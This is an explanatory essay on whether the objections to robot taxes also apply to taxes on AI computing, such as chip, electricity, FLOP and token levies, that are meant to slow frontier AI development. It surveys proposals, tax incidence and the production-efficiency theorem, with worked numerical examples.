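# Taxing AI Computing to Slow Frontier Development: What the Robot-Tax Debate Implies

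## What are robot taxes and compute levies?

A robot tax is any tax meant to raise the cost of replacing workers with machines. A compute levy is any tax based on AI chips, the capacity or electricity use of data centers, or the amount of calculation that AI models perform. Economists and tax lawyers have argued over robot taxes since 2017, and many of them think these taxes could not work in practice. Compute levies are a newer idea. Governments could use them to slow down frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. If robot taxes are unworkable, is a tax on frontier AI computing unworkable for the same reasons?

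### The robot-tax debate

The idea reached a wide public in February 2017. Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, had written a report on robotics law that suggested taxing the work of robots, or charging a fee for using them, to pay for retraining displaced workers. The Parliament adopted the report but removed the tax, according to tax lawyer Robert Kovacev's *A Taxing Dilemma* (2020). A day later, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates endorsed a robot tax. He argued that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays tax on that income, so if a robot takes over the job, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level" (quoted in Morris, *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*, 2017). Gates also wanted to slow the spread of automation, at least temporarily, according to the original Quartz interview, *The robot that takes your job should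 pay taxes, says Bill Gates* (2017).

A year later, Abbott and Bogenschneider's *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* (2018) made the legal case, arguing that American tax law encourages firms to automate even where a person would do the job more cheaply. In their example, a robot costs $50,000 over some period, and an employee with the same output costs $45,000. The firm would keep the employee before tax, but tax breaks that apply only to the robot bring its cost down to $40,000, so the firm automates.

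Part of that advantage is payroll tax. Employer and employee together pay 12.4 percent of wages for Social Security and 2.9 percent for Medicare, and neither tax applies to robots. Another part is timing. A firm deducts wages from its taxable income as it pays them, but it can deduct much of a machine's price early. In an example from Abbott and Bogenschneider, a robot and a worker each cost a firm $100,000 over seven years. In the first year, the firm deducts $50,000 of the robot's price but only a seventh of the wages, about $14,300. At the 21 percent federal corporate tax rate, the firm saves $10,500 in tax that year on the robot and $3,000 on the worker. The totals are equal by year seven, but a tax saving is worth more the earlier it comes. Congress widened the gap in December 2017 by allowing expensing, which lets a firm deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year of purchase and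 raises the robot's first-year saving to $21,000.

Opponents of robot taxes often accept this diagnosis. In *Taxing the Robots*, Mazur (2019) agreed that the law undertaxes income from capital and overtaxes income from labor, but concluded that legislators should correct the imbalance across all capital income rather than single out robots.

Supporters of robot taxes have proposed several designs. The most literal is a levy on the machine or its use. A 2017 bill in the Swiss canton of Geneva would have charged shops 10,000 francs a month for each automated checkout, and Nevada adopted a 3 percent tax on driverless-car fares the same year. Abbott and Bogenschneider suggested taxing layoffs instead. Many American states already charge employers with more layoffs more for unemployment insurance, and a federal "automation tax" could use the same records, provided the Treasury could tell which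 layoffs automation had caused. They also outlined a tax that applies when a company's profits are high relative to its wage bill. An earlier proposal by William Meisel used sales per employee, because he argued that companies can manipulate profits more easily than sales. Abbott and Bogenschneider objected that this would penalize discount retailers, which have high sales but thin margins.

The mildest design cuts an existing tax break, as South Korea has done. Large Korean firms could claim a tax credit of 3 percent of what they spent on automation equipment, and smaller firms 7 percent. A law of early 2018 cut both rates by two percentage points, so a large firm's credit on a million dollars of equipment fell from $30,000 to $10,000. Newspapers called it the world's first robot tax. Kovacev notes that installations of industrial robots in Korea fell in 2017, for the first time since 2012,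 but doubts that this proves anything. The doubt is justified because the fall came before the law, and a firm that expects its credit to shrink has a reason to buy sooner.

### Three practical objections

A robot owns nothing and earns nothing, so a person or a company has to pay any tax on it. Kovacev lists the robot's manufacturer, the business that buys it, and the customers who buy what it makes as possible payers. A legislature can decide which of them sends the money to the government, but not which of them ends up poorer, which economists call the incidence of the tax. In *Do robots dream of paying taxes?*, a paper for the think tank Bruegel, Christie (2021) explains that a firm can pass the burden on by charging its customers more or by paying the robot's maker less. Christie expects the tax to hurt small firms more than the large ones that could best afford it. A flat charge per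 robot would also weigh more heavily on small firms, since a family workshop would pay as much per machine as a Fortune 500 company.

Critics say the word "robot" is vague enough to invite avoidance, the lawful rearrangement of activity to owe less tax. In *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*, Summers (2017), a former US Treasury Secretary, asked why a tax should fall on robots and not on boarding-pass kiosks, word processors or mobile banking. He doubted that the tax authority could distinguish machines that save labor from machines that enhance it. Brookings' *Tax not the robots* describes an attempt to define robots for a government survey of American manufacturers. The definition included machines that weld and pack but excluded driverless forklifts. A tax based on it would fall on factories but not warehouses, while a definition broad enough to cover software might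 include ordinary bookkeeping programs. Courts have also struggled to classify machines for tax purposes. When a Maryland court had to decide whether the mechanical mouse at Chuck E. Cheese restaurants gave a taxable "performance", it held that a pre-programmed machine has no skill to perform with.

Kovacev also sees no solution in taxing something other than the machine. A charge for displaced workers would be hard to apply to a firm that buys a robot and fires nobody, or that lays off unskilled staff and hires technicians. A charge on income from robots would force every firm to divide its profits between its machines and its people, and firms would have every reason to choose the division that reduced their tax. Even Abbott and Bogenschneider expected companies to rush layoffs through before an automation tax took effect, so they wanted to backdate the measurement.

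Relocation means moving the taxed activity, or the profit from it, to another jurisdiction. Kovacev writes that a tax in San Francisco may send robots across the bay, one in California may send them to Nevada, and one in the United States may send them to Mexico or China. Summers thought that taxes on technology would drive production offshore and create no jobs at home. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, writes in *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019) that until the late 1970s the American economy was closed enough that a high corporate tax might reduce investment but did little to move it abroad. Since then countries have competed for mobile investment, and Taiwan, for example, has offered tax credits for automation. Abbott and Bogenschneider concede that multinationals might invest elsewhere if a single country disallowed deductions for robots, but they argue that such firms would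 go to another high-tax country, because a deduction is worth nothing where the tax rate is zero.

### What frontier labs compute

Economists have begun to discuss the two kinds of tax together. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) assesses taxes on robots, compute and tokens as parts of one problem. Objections to robot taxes have also carried over to compute taxes. TaxProf Blog's digest of current proposals, *NY Times: How to Tax AI*, quotes a headline by the economist Brian Albrecht: "A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea."

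A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, together with the program that uses them. Training sets the parameters' values. The training program has the model predict the next token (usually a word or part of one) in a stretch of text, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It does this over trillions of tokens. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as writing code, and the program adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more likely.

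All of this is arithmetic, and one can count it. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a decimal number. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need about 1,900 years to do this, while 20,000 such chips would need about five weeks. "Compute" can mean the chips, data centers and electricity used, or the amount of calculation they perform.

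A lab's spending on research and development (R&D) compute covers more than the training run that produces the final model. It also includes the compute researchers use beforehand to try out ideas on small models, generate training material with existing models, and start runs that they abandon when something goes wrong.

Inference is running a finished model to answer requests or do work. It takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the model above would use 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a thousand-token answer, which takes one chip one second. Sixty billion such answers would use as much compute as the training run. A service with a hundred million daily users who each ask ten questions a day would generate that many in two months.

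AI developers can use much of the same hardware for experiments, training and inference. A levy on chips or electricity therefore falls on all three, while a token tax, which charges for each unit of text a model processes, falls mainly on inference.

### How a tax changes what people do

Suppose gasoline sells for $4.00 a gallon and the government adds a tax of 80 cents, or 20 percent. The price at the pump rises to $4.60. The station sends the whole 80 cents to the treasury, but drivers bear 60 cents of it. The station and its suppliers bear the other 20 cents, because they now keep $3.80 a gallon instead of $4.00. This split is the incidence of the tax. Pass-through is the share of the tax that buyers pay through a higher price, here 60/80, or 75 percent.

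How much less people then drive depends on elasticity, the percentage change in a quantity when its price changes by one percent. If the elasticity of demand for gasoline is −0.4, then

change in quantity ≈ elasticity × pass-through × tax rate = −0.4 × 0.75 × 20% = −6%

A town that used to buy 1,000 gallons a day now buys 940. If either elasticity or pass-through is close to zero, the town buys nearly as much as before, however much revenue the tax raises.

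Driving also harms people who are not in the car, through fumes and congestion. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, makes people pay for the harm they do to others. If each gallon of fuel does 80 cents of damage to others, a tax of 80 cents a gallon adds that cost to the price, and drivers skip trips worth less to them than their full cost. Supporters of a robot tax sometimes use the same reasoning, treating lost jobs as the harm.

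### Three aims

Avi-Yonah (2025), a tax scholar, distinguishes three goals of taxation: revenue, redistribution and regulation. Regulation here means changing what people do, such as getting them to burn less fuel by taxing it. One tax can serve more than one goal, but the goals conflict. The tax above would raise $800 a day from the town if driving didn't change. Because people drive less, it raises $752, and the more it reduces driving, the less it raises.

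Robot taxes have had all three goals, often in the same proposal. Gates wanted to slow automation and use the proceeds to fund other work. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles wanted to redistribute income. In their economic model, described in Kellogg Insight's *How a "Robot Tax" Could Reduce Income Inequality* (2017), making robots more expensive raises the wages of the routine workers who compete with them. Christie wants to raise modest sums for retraining and early retirement, at a rate that profitable companies will pay without cutting back on new technology.

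A levy meant to slow frontier AI is designed to discourage training rather than raise revenue. Suppose a lab planning a training run learns that it will owe $200 million in tax on it. The levy works if the lab cancels the run or makes do with a much smaller one, even though the treasury then collects little or nothing. It fails if the lab pays the full amount and trains the model on schedule.

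## Which taxes on AI computing exist or are proposed, and which reach frontier training?

A tax base is the quantity or value that a government taxes. For AI computing, it could be the price of chips, a data center's electricity use or revenue, the arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, a lab's total R&D compute, or the tokens a lab sells. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ten possible taxes on data centers, two on chips and one on tokens. None of the 34 is a tax on the FLOP in a training run, the base that would target frontier development most directly.

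| Tax base | Who pays | What the tax authority counts | Costs it raises | American examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buyer, importer or exporter | Price of the chips | Training and inference | Tariffs, export fees, sales tax, an end to expensing |
| Data centers | Operator | Electricity, reserved capacity or revenue | Training and inference | Virginia's tax; the Salinas, Warren and Wyden proposals |
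| FLOP in a training run | Lab | Arithmetic operations | The final training run | None on Ramzanali's list |
| R&D compute | Lab | All computing except work for customers | Experiments and training | None on Ramzanali's list |
| Tokens | Seller of the model's output | Number or value of tokens | Mainly inference | Casar's bill |

### Chips

A tariff makes imported chips more expensive, whatever the buyer uses them for. An export fee raises costs only for foreign buyers and may leave more chips for domestic ones.

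The United States has tried both, but as introduced, neither measure made it more expensive to train a model there. In August 2025, the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the federal government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In January 2026, President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, but exempted chips for American data centers. The tariff was mainly a way to collect money on chips passing through the United States from Taiwan to China.

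Most American states also have a general sales tax that could cover AI chips, but many exempt data centers from it. Uptime Institute (2026), which studies the data-center industry, reports that Virginia's exemption saved operators about $1.94 billion on $33.2 billion of purchases in fiscal year 2025, or 5.8 percent of the price. Repealing the exemption would therefore act as a 5.8 percent tax on chips and the equipment around them.

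### Expensing as a subsidy for chips

Federal law also makes chips cheaper through expensing, which lets a company deduct their whole price at once. A profitable cloud company that buys $1 billion of AI chips saves $210 million in tax that year, at the 21 percent corporate rate. Without expensing, it would spread the deductions over six tax years under the ordinary schedule for computers, saving $42 million in the first year, followed by $67.2 million, $40.3 million, $24.2 million, $24.2 million and $12.1 million.

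The total is $210 million either way, but if the company could earn 8 percent a year on the money, the delayed savings are worth less today:

value of expensing = 210 − (42 + 67.2/1.08 + 40.3/1.08² + 24.2/1.08³ + 24.2/1.08⁴ + 12.1/1.08⁵) ≈ 210 − 184 = $26 million

Ending expensing would thus cost this buyer about as much as a one-time tax of 2.6 percent on the chips. The equivalent tax is 1.7 percent at a 5 percent return and 3.6 percent at a 12 percent return. The effect on cash is larger, since the company would have $168 million less in the first year, which matters if it is borrowing to build.

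A firm gains from an early deduction only if it has profits to deduct it from. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. They benefit mainly when the companies that rent them chips pass on some of the saving. The direct gains go to large, profitable builders. Ramzanali cites figures from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group, that put Meta's federal tax breaks in 2025 at $13.7 billion, Amazon's at $17.4 billion, Alphabet's at $18.4 billion and Microsoft's at $18.7 billion. These totals include every federal break, so expensing accounts for only part of them. Meta's effective tax rate was 3.6 percent and Amazon's was 1.4 percent.

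Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July 2026 to end expensing for data centers, as Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed the same change in August. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would end expensing for equipment that supplies new data centers, which seems to leave it in place for new chips in existing ones.

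Wyden's staff call the incentive unnecessary because companies are building anyway, spending roughly $700 billion this year. According to Leddy, Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute also expects companies to build data centers without subsidies, though he warns that blocking the centers would send them abroad. If they are right, ending expensing would raise revenue without slowing companies much.

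### Electricity and data centers

Since July 1, 2026, Virginia has charged data centers 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour they use. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as apparently the first American tax tied directly to data-center electricity. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) covers facilities with at least one megawatt of capacity and expires at the end of June 2028. Whoever pays the electricity bill owes the tax, as do operators that generate their own power.

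Uptime Institute calculates that a 100-megawatt data center running at 90 percent of capacity would owe about $8.7 million a year. The charge is small for a training run. Suppose each of the 20,000 chips in the earlier example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, and rents for $2 an hour. Five weeks of training would use about 23 million kilowatt-hours. The tax would add $260,000, or less than 1 percent, to a rental bill of $33 million.

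Virginia also caps its revenue from the tax at $600 million a year and refunds any excess to operators in proportion to the tax they paid. Data centers reach the cap at an average load of about 6.2 gigawatts. At twice that load, they would get half their tax back, and the effective rate would fall to 0.55 cents. The tax therefore weakens as computing grows, which is the opposite of what a government trying to restrain growth would want.

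Virginia's legislators had no such aim. They kept the sales-tax exemption, which in fiscal 2025 was worth more than three times the electricity tax's annual cap. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) presents the combination as a possible model for other states, which would subsidize the investment and then charge for the costs the data center imposes once it is running.

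A federal version would cost operators about the same. In August 2026, Representative Andrea Salinas introduced the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, which would charge data centers above one megawatt 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity. The bill would split the money equally among five funds for purposes such as housing, parkland and toxic-waste cleanup. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a "reasonable" excise on data-center energy, scaled so that the largest operators pay the most, according to Particle.news' *Warren Proposes Energy Tax on Data Centers to Fund Worker Protections*. Her article in *Time* proposing the excise also called for higher taxes on corporations and billionaires.

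Electricity is easy to measure because utilities already meter it. Faivre and Cen point out that a government could instead tax reserved capacity, meaning the power that a data center has asked the grid to hold ready for it. A tax on use rewards efficient chips, while a tax on reserved capacity rewards steady, predictable demand. Ohio's utility regulator already has a similar charge, though it is a tariff rather than a tax. Large data centers must pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This would be more costly for a lab that trains in bursts than for one that keeps its chips busy all year.

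Neither tax base separates AI from other computing. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity that runs a search engine counts as AI-related if the search results later become training data. An electricity tax avoids that question by covering all the power a data center uses, including power for email and video.

Wyden's proposal would also tax the gross receipts of data-center operators, meaning their revenue before subtracting any costs. The August white paper gave the rate only as "low single-digit". The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes the draft legislative text that Wyden released on October 23, 2026, which would also end research credits for data centers. The text is a discussion draft, circulated for comment, and has no legal force.

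A tax on receipts could easily miss training, because when a company like Google trains a model in its own data center, no customer pays for the computing. The white paper proposes taxing either the data center's actual receipts or its "deemed" receipts, whichever are higher. Deemed receipts are the data center's costs plus a profit margin. If a data center costs $2.5 billion a year, including wages, electricity and a share of the price of its chips and buildings, a 10 percent margin brings its deemed receipts to $2.75 billion. A 3 percent tax on that amount would be $82.5 million, which would raise the cost of training there by 3.3 percent.

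The staff suggest applying this rule to operators with more than $25 billion of data-center assets. They would also apply it where a customer takes more than half of a facility's output and spends at least $2 billion a year on data-center services. That would cover a lab that rents all its chips, if it rents on a large enough scale. The white paper covers services to American customers from data centers in space, but leaves open how to treat data centers in other countries.

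### FLOP and R&D compute

A FLOP tax would charge a lab based on the amount of arithmetic in a training run. Legislators have used this measure to decide which models to regulate, rather than to set a tax. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer. The earlier example, with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would exceed that threshold.

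At $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the lab would owe $24 million on that run, or 72 percent of its $33 million rental bill. If the tax applied only to FLOP above the European threshold, the lab would owe $14 million, and a university training a small model would owe nothing. A fixed charge per FLOP also becomes a larger share of the rental bill as hardware improves. If new chips halved the rental cost of the same computation, the full $24 million charge would rise from 72 to 144 percent of the bill. A percentage tax on chips or receipts would fall along with prices.

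A tax on the final training run alone would miss the experiments that led up to it, and a lab might respond by doing more small tests and fewer large runs. A tax on all R&D compute would cover both the experiments and the final run, but the lab or its cloud provider would have to separate research from serving customers, which often happen on the same chips. Cloud companies already record what kinds of workload their customers run, according to Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, but whether a tax authority could rely on those records depends on auditing.

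Current tax law can subsidize AI computing. The federal research credit lowers taxes for companies that spend money on research, and it can cover rented computing. Wyden's draft would withdraw the credit for data centers, which would be a small step toward taxing R&D compute.

### Tokens

A tax on tokens applies later, when the model's output reaches a customer. On August 6, 2026, Representative Greg Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), and the House referred it to two committees. It would fund public jobs in fields such as construction and child care. This bill and those of Salinas and Warner will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027.

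*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that, at an unemployment rate of 5 percent or less, a large AI company would owe 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is higher. The rates would rise with unemployment. Casar told the *New York Times*, in an interview that TaxProf Blog excerpts, that using both measures would stop companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token" to escape the tax.

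At the starting rates, though, companies would usually pay the tax based on revenue. For a company that charges $10 billion for tokens worth $10 billion, the tax would be $200 million based on tokens and $300 million based on revenue, and the company would pay the larger amount. A company would pay the token-based amount only if its tokens were worth more than one and a half times its taxable revenue, for example because it gave many away. In practice, the bill resembles the 3 percent tax on revenue from model use that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested.

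Models with downloadable weights need a separate rule because their developer may sell no tokens. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), Casar's office says the company running such a model would pay if it used the model to reduce workforce costs.

Casar's office describes the base as the tokens that companies sell, which would leave training untaxed. According to PolicyRisk's online summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the base is the market value of tokens "processed", with exceptions for some research. That wording could also cover training, since a lab processes tokens when it trains a model. Even then, the tax would be small. At a market price of $1 per million tokens, the 20 trillion tokens in the earlier example would be worth $20 million, and the lab would owe $400,000.

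An earlier version of Casar's plan would have come closer to a training tax. According to Puresource News, it would have charged companies for tokens and for the computing power they use to train and run models. Casar wanted the tax partly "to slow down job loss", according to an excerpt from an American Prospect article. That is a reason to make AI more expensive to use, but little reason to make it more expensive to develop.

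Irwin and colleagues propose a purer token tax, a surcharge on inference at the point of sale. At a 10 percent rate, an AI company would pay the government 10 cents for every $1 of tokens a customer buys. The revenue would go to the customer's country, even if that country has no data centers or labs. Rates would vary by model family because models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. Small companies would be exempt.

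The proposal covers only final consumption. Households would pay the tax on a chatbot subscription, but a business that bought a chatbot to use in its own operations would not. Irwin and colleagues chose this limit to avoid discouraging investment in AI, following the standard economic argument against taxing what firms buy to produce something else. The limit excludes training and much of the work in which AI replaces employees.

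Irwin and colleagues raise the same concern when they compare a token tax with a FLOP tax. They rate both taxes highly for ease of auditing, but rate the risk to innovation as high for a FLOP tax and low for a token tax. These ratings are one-word judgments in a table, with no estimate to support them, but it is plausible that a FLOP tax poses the greater risk. A government that wanted to slow frontier labs would prefer the FLOP tax for that reason, since what Irwin and colleagues count as a risk would be its purpose.

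Irwin and colleagues have another objection to a FLOP tax, which also applies when the aim is to slow frontier development. Suppose a company improves its model so that it can write the same website with half the FLOP. The FLOP tax on that website falls by half, although the model displaces just as much human work, whereas a token tax would stay the same. Similarly, if a lab finds a way to train an equally capable model with half the arithmetic, its FLOP tax on training falls by half. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining a FLOP tax with a token tax.

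A token tax could still slow training indirectly by leaving labs with less money. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion from its models, spends $4 billion on serving customers and puts the other $6 billion into R&D. A 3 percent tax on its revenue takes $300 million. If the lab can't raise prices or find new investors, it has to cut its R&D budget by 5 percent. A fast-growing lab might raise more capital, although investors would pay less for a company whose future sales will be taxed.

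But a token tax could also shift computing from customers to research for a while. If customers use fewer tokens because of the tax, some of the lab's chips will sit idle. The lab has already paid for these chips or signed a long contract for them, so it can use them for experiments at little extra cost.

### How much of a lab's computing each tax would cover

How much these differences matter depends on how labs use their computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on R&D and $2 billion on inference. The final training runs of released models took a minority of the R&D share, and most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models.

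If the final runs cost $1 billion, other R&D accounts for $4 billion. A tax on all chips or all data-center electricity would cover the whole $7 billion, a tax on R&D compute would cover $5 billion (71 percent), and a tax on final training runs would cover $1 billion (14 percent). A token tax would cover the activity behind the $2 billion not spent on R&D (29 percent), or less if it exempted business customers.

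These figures describe one company in one year. A lab that has gained many users since then may spend a larger share on inference, and one with few customers may spend almost everything on R&D. Inference can also be part of R&D, because a lab may use a finished model to write training material for the next one. A tax on chips or electricity would raise the cost of that work however the lab classified it, but would also raise the cost of a hospital's chatbot by the same percentage.

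## Does the economic case against taxing robots hold when the aim is to slow development?

Chips, electricity, training runs and industrial robots are all inputs, meaning that companies pay for them to make something else. Much of the opposition to robot taxes and compute levies rests on economists' general argument against taxing inputs.

### Why economists would leave inputs untaxed

Diamond and Mirrlees proved the production-efficiency theorem in *Optimal Taxation* (1971). To raise money or redistribute income, a government usually has to use taxes that discourage something useful. They showed that, under certain conditions, a government should still let firms produce as efficiently as they can and tax only what households buy and earn, not the intermediate goods that firms use to make other goods.

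Suppose 100 factories each need a month of packing. With a robot, the job costs $8,000 ($6,000 to rent the robot and $2,000 for its operator). By hand, it costs $10,000 at half the factories and $15,000 at the other half, where the goods are heavier, so all 100 rent robots.

The government then puts a 50 percent tax on robot rental, which raises the cost of the robot method to $11,000. Fifty factories switch to packing by hand. They pay no tax, but each spends $2,000 more than before for the same work. The other fifty keep their robots and pay $3,000 each in tax.

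revenue = 50 × $3,000 = $150,000

waste = 50 × $2,000 = $100,000

A tax of $1,500 on each factory's finished goods would also raise $150,000. No factory could avoid it by changing its methods, so all 100 would keep their robots. The robot tax raises the same revenue but costs the factories $250,000 in total, and the extra $100,000 is wasted.

Much standard policy advice rests on this result. *Optimal Inefficient Production* lists equal taxation of different industries, no taxes on intermediate goods, and free trade. In *Optimal Intermediate Good Taxation*, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2026) model an economy with two industries, one of which makes materials for the other. They also find that the government does best to leave sales of the materials untaxed, even though it has to rely on taxes that change behavior.

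The theorem holds only if the government can tax each good and each kind of labor at its own rate. Firms must also compete, because when a few sellers can set prices, the best tax system may include taxes on inputs. Market prices must also cover all the costs of production, including harm to outsiders. Economists who defend robot taxes have mostly questioned whether governments can tax each kind of labor separately, but for frontier AI the condition about harm matters more.

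### Models that favor a robot tax

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models an economy with routine workers, whom robots can replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. The tax authority can see what people earn but not what kind of worker they are. Suppose a routine worker earns $20 an hour, or $800 for a 40-hour week, and the government wants to top up that income. An engineer who earns $50 an hour could earn $800 in 16 hours and collect the same top-up. If the payment is too generous, engineers will cut their hours to get it.

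A robot tax eases this problem by narrowing the wage gap. If it raises the routine wage to $22 and lowers the engineer's to $48, the routine worker earns $880 a week, and the engineer has to work more than 18 hours to match that. Imitation becomes less attractive, so the government can offer routine workers more.

In the 2020 revision of their paper, Rebelo and colleagues put the best robot tax rate at 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the one after that, then zero. In their model, older routine workers cannot change occupation, so helping them does not affect anyone's choice of career. Young people can still choose, and generous support for routine work would give them less reason to train for other work. Automation also raises total tax revenue in the model, so the tax does not serve Gates's purpose of replacing lost taxes on wages.

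*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about how factories work. Its formula depends mainly on how robots change wages at each level of income, which economists can estimate from data. One estimate it uses found that each additional robot per thousand American workers lowered wages by about 0.4 percent. According to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), the published version recommends a tax of 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value. The best rate may fall as robots spread, because each new robot then does less to widen inequality.

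*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) arrives at a higher rate with a different argument. Suppose a task costs an employer $100 in wages, of which $30 goes to tax, and the remaining $70 is the least the worker would accept for doing it. A machine can do the task for $99, so the firm automates to save $1. If the worker then stays out of work, society has spent $99 on a task that would have taken $70 worth of the worker's time.

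By their estimates, the United States taxed labor at 25.5 to 33.5 percent in the 2010s and equipment and software at about 10 percent. The best rates would have been 18.2 percent for labor and 26.7 percent for capital, and with those rates there would be no reason to tax automation separately. If Congress kept the existing rates, the best automation tax would be 10.15 percent. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15 percent, and employment would rise by 1.14 percent.

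Critics dispute the premise that American law favors machines. Law professor Daniel Hemel, in *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?*, argues that the answer depends on which tax system is used for comparison. If someone earns $10, saves it for a year at 10 percent interest and then spends it, a 40 percent tax on all income leaves $6.36, and a 40 percent tax on spending leaves $6.60. A 40 percent tax on wages and 20 percent on interest, which is closer to American practice, leaves $6.48. That treats the saver better than a pure income tax would, but worse than a tax on spending. This is a good objection to legal scholars who infer a bias from the difference in rates, but it applies less to Acemoglu and colleagues, who calculate which rates would be best instead of assuming that equal rates are neutral.

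The result supporting a 10 percent tax is more vulnerable to evidence about jobs. Watson's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* cites a study of 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 in which robots raised productivity and wages without reducing total hours worked. If most automation has these effects, displaced workers find other jobs, and the case for the tax weakens.

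All these models justify a robot tax by its effect on wages or employment, so a government can't use their rates to decide how heavily to tax frontier training to reduce other dangers. Acemoglu and colleagues come closest to addressing development in an extension to their model, where inventors can choose between technology that replaces workers and technology that makes them more useful. The government then has a reason to steer research away from automation, even if it already taxes capital and labor at the best rates. This is an argument for redirecting research, but a tax on all R&D compute would slow every kind of AI research alike.

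### South Korea's smaller tax credit

In 2018, South Korea cut its tax credit for automation by two percentage points for large and medium-sized firms but not for small ones, which offers some evidence on what happens when robots become more expensive. In a study included in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (2026), Braun and four co-authors compared Korean industries with the same industries in Japan from 2014 to 2021, and larger Korean firms with similar small ones.

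Robot installations in Korea fell by about 30 percent relative to Japan. Installations in the two countries had followed similar paths before 2018, so this comparison is better evidence than the drop in Korean installations that Kovacev noted for 2017. Affected firms also cut their yearly investment by about 3 percent of total assets relative to small firms.

If a credit cut worth 2 percent of a robot's price reduces purchases by 30 percent, the elasticity is about −15, which is surprisingly large compared with −0.4 in the gasoline example. Other studies have also found that investment reacts strongly to small tax changes. Braun cites one in which losing an early deduction for 40 percent of an asset's cost reduced investment by 17 to 20 percent. Braun calculates that such a deduction would be worth about 1.8 percent of the price in Korea.

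Still, the credit may not have caused the whole drop. Tax records show that only about a quarter of large firms used it, so it could explain a 30 percent fall only if those firms bought most of Korea's robots or cut back very sharply. Anything else that affected Korean factories but not Japanese ones after 2017 would also show up in the comparison. And the change fell just short of statistical significance when measured in numbers of robots instead of percentages.

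Firms that were short of money cut investment by 5 to 5.5 percent of their assets and did not hire workers to compensate. Firms with easier access to money kept investing, but apparently in things other than automation. They hired about 4 percent more workers, and their sales and profits rose. On average, employment did not change significantly.

The rise in profits suggests that the credit had been paying some firms to buy robots they were better off without, although ITIF (2026) presents the study as a warning that robot taxes could stifle innovation. The production-efficiency theorem counts against subsidizing particular inputs as well as taxing them, so Korea's cut may have made production more efficient. The same reasoning doesn't support ending expensing for data centers alone, because American law allows expensing for most other equipment too.

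The Korean case shows that a small tax change can slow the adoption of a technology. But little can be inferred from it about how strongly frontier labs would react to a tax on computing, because a factory can use workers instead of a robot, while a lab can't use people to do 10²⁵ calculations.

### From robots to compute

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, apply the theorem directly to AI. They argue that a compute tax, like "taxing steel during the industrial revolution", would slow the growth that pays for public services. Like Irwin and colleagues, they would tax only the AI that consumers buy. Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in the analysis.

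They make an exception for a more distant future in which AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest nearly everything they earn. The exception is about revenue rather than the danger of such systems. Taxes on wages, consumption and profits would bring in little, so governments might have to tax the resources the systems accumulate.

Economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that a tax on computing raises costs in drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection and many other fields. He adds that the tax compounds along the supply chain, but this happens only if governments tax several stages, such as the chips, then the data center, then the tokens. If computing makes up a tenth of a drug company's costs, a single 20 percent compute tax raises its total costs by about 2 percent.

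Albrecht also quotes Pascual Restrepo asking the *Wall Street Journal*, "Why do you want to increase the cost of all of that?" His objection is consistent with the 10 percent automation tax he helped calculate. That tax would apply only where machines take over work that people do nearly as cheaply, and in one version of the plan Congress would lower other taxes on capital at the same time. A tax on every chip would also apply to computing that replaces nobody.

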